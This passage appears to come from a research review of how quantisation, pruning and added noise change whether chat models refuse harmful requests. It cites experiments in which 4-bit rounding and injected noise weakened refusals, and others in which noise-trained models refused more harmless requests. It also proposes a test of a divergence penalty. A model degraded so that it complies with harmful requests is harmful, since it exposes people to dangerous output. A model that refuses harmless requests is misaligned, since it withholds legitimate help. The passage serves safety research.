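Increasing LLaDA's rounds from 64 to 512 reduced the points lost to noise from 15.4 to 2.9, but took nearly eight times the time and energy. In the ASSERT simulations by Feng, Xie and colleagues, however, standard image generation got much worse when the number of steps was large. One possible reason for the difference is that text consists of discrete choices, so a small error disappears if the most probable token stays the same, whereas an image carries every small error into the next step.

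### Rare prompts in an average

The average divergence can be low even when a model's outputs change greatly on a few inputs. If 1% of prompts have a divergence of 2 and the rest have 0.001, the mean is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

If we consider only whether a model refuses a request, and the clean network refuses with probability 0.95, then a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a fall to about 0.94, and a divergence of 2 to a fall to about 0.10. If every prompt had the mean divergence of 0.021, the perturbed copy would still refuse with probability 0.89. The mean would be the same if the copy refused with probability of about 0.10 on 1% of prompts and about 0.94 on the rest.

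Averaging over tokens hides the change further. Kaya cites evidence that the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. If a 200-token reply has a divergence of 2 at its first token and 0.001 at the others, its average is 0.011. If 1% of replies are like this and all other tokens have a divergence of 0.001, the overall average rises from 0.001 to only 0.0011.

This affects training as well as measurement. In the example with whole prompts, the rare prompts contribute 95% of the total penalty, so training would mainly act to preserve the model's outputs on them. In the average over tokens, they contribute about 10%. If the training text contains no such requests, they contribute nothing in either case.

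### Refusals after the weights change

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in a late stage that uses far less data than the rest of training. Such requests are a small part of ordinary text, so benchmark scores and average divergence are poor measures of whether a model still refuses them after compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes this argument about quantisation, pointing out that the usual objective, a small reconstruction error, does not measure safety behaviour.

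Kaya compared 4-bit models with their originals on two sets of tests. The first made refusal unusually difficult, and the second used prompts based on tactics real users have tried to get round refusals. After rounding, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers more often on the first set (24.2%, up from 18.0%), and Llama-3.2-3B complied less often on the second (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Llama also refused more harmless requests in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A third model showed no significant change on either set.

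To test whether any perturbation of this size would have had the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding error E with other errors of equal length. The table gives the change in harmful or unwanted compliance, in percentage points, for each model in the setting where it had shifted.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit rounding, w + E | +6.2 | −10.3 |
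| Reversed error, w − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, mean of six draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |

A first-order expansion predicts this pattern. If P is the probability of refusing, a small perturbation δ changes it by about δᵀ∇P. This change switches sign when δ does, and averages to zero over random noise with mean zero. Halving δ also halves the change in P, but cuts the divergence, ½δᵀFδ, to a quarter. Small perturbations can therefore change behaviour meaningfully while the divergence stays close to zero. When Kaya applied half of Llama's rounding error, the average log-probability of the original model's replies fell by just 0.005 per token, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

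Random errors had a near-zero effect on average, but each chip keeps the same errors, so compliance can still shift on a single chip. Llama's compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points across the six random draws of errors. The evidence is limited to those six draws and to small models. Kaya alone supplied the human labels. Qwen's shift was 19.4 points under those labels, with a wide margin of error, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

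The earlier audits that Kaya reviews disagree about whether quantised models refuse more or less, as one would expect if rounding errors push models in different directions. There is less evidence on pruning. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the smallest 10% to 20% of weights weakened refusals, severely in some small models and less in others. It suggests that safety training depends on low-magnitude weights. If so, the Gaussian approximation would poorly describe magnitude pruning's effect on safety.

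Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations instead of the weights. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27% across most of the open models they tested. This result is partly built into their procedure, because they chose noise levels for each model at which its score clearly differed from the baseline. Qwen2.5 was an exception, going straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text. Shahani and Scheutz attribute this to its reinforcement learning, but one model is too little evidence to establish that, and a smaller Qwen2.5 was the one whose safeguards weakened under Kaya's rounding.

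They also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. The experiment for this conclusion varied the amount of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, so it is stronger evidence about fine-tuning in general than about safety training.

### Refusals in models trained with noise

Büchel and colleagues measured refusals in their noise-trained models with XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The figures after ± are standard deviations over noise draws.

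| Model | Harmful refused, no noise | Harmful refused, noise | Harmless refused, no noise | Harmless refused, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, original | 82.0% | 73.3 ± 6.7% | 18.4% | 11.4 ± 4.4% |
| Phi-3, analogue training | 81.5% | 80.7 ± 2.5% | 16.0% | 16.5 ± 3.1% |
| Phi-3, 4-bit training | 84.5% | 82.0 ± 3.3% | 19.2% | 17.2 ± 1.8% |
| Llama, original | 77.0% | 79.1 ± 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.4 ± 4.1% |
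| Llama, analogue training | 88.5% | 87.5 ± 2.4% | 16.4% | 16.7 ± 4.3% |
| Llama, 4-bit training | 94.5% | 92.6 ± 2.1% | 29.6% | 30.7 ± 5.7% |

Noise made the original Phi-3 refuse fewer requests of every kind and the original Llama refuse slightly more. After analogue training, noise hardly changed the average refusal rates. The spread in refusal rates between chips matters more, since the expansion above predicts that random errors will push different chips in different directions. For harmful requests, analogue training reduced this spread by more than 60% in Phi-3 and more than 70% in Llama. But training with 4-bit weights, which uses distillation and no random noise, reduced it about as much, so the benefit may come from something the two methods share. For harmless requests, the spread did not fall consistently.

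The training also changed Llama's refusals when no noise was added. Although it was trained only to match the original model's outputs, it refused 11.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests and twice as many of the harmless ones. Text that the model writes from scratch probably contains few such requests, so the trained model may match the original well on average but differ greatly on rare inputs.

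*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) proposes using zeroth-order optimisation in safety training to make safeguards more robust. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates gradients from the loss at perturbed weights, so it is closer to noise injection than to methods that compare outputs.

### A test of the penalty

None of these studies trains a language model with the output-divergence penalty and then measures its safety behaviour after a perturbation. Büchel and colleagues come closest, but they distil from a frozen teacher, combine this with clipping, and do not report refusals for a version without noise or for one without distillation.

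A direct test would start from one chat model and continue its training in four ways, with the same data, number of steps and weight clipping:

- with the task loss alone;
- with noise injection;
- with the penalty, computed on ordinary text;
- with the penalty, computed on a mixture of ordinary text and safety-relevant prompts.

The experimenters would first check whether the unperturbed models still refuse harmful requests. The penalty compares a network only with its own current outputs, so it stays low if training erodes refusals in both the clean network and the perturbed copy. They would then apply many draws of Gaussian noise, several kinds of rounding and several levels of pruning, and judge complete replies to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them.

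They should report the mean and maximum divergence separately for ordinary and safety-relevant prompts, and separately for the first few tokens. For random noise, they should mainly track the spread of refusal rates between draws, because the average shift may be near zero even in an unprotected model. Testing an 8-bit version of each model would show how many judgements change for no important reason. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit rounding changed between 3% and 10% of judgements but left the overall rates about the same.

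If the penalty on ordinary text lowers the divergence on ordinary prompts but leaves refusals as variable as before, it does not protect the model's outputs on inputs missing from the training data. The fourth model would then show whether adding those inputs is enough to stabilize refusals.
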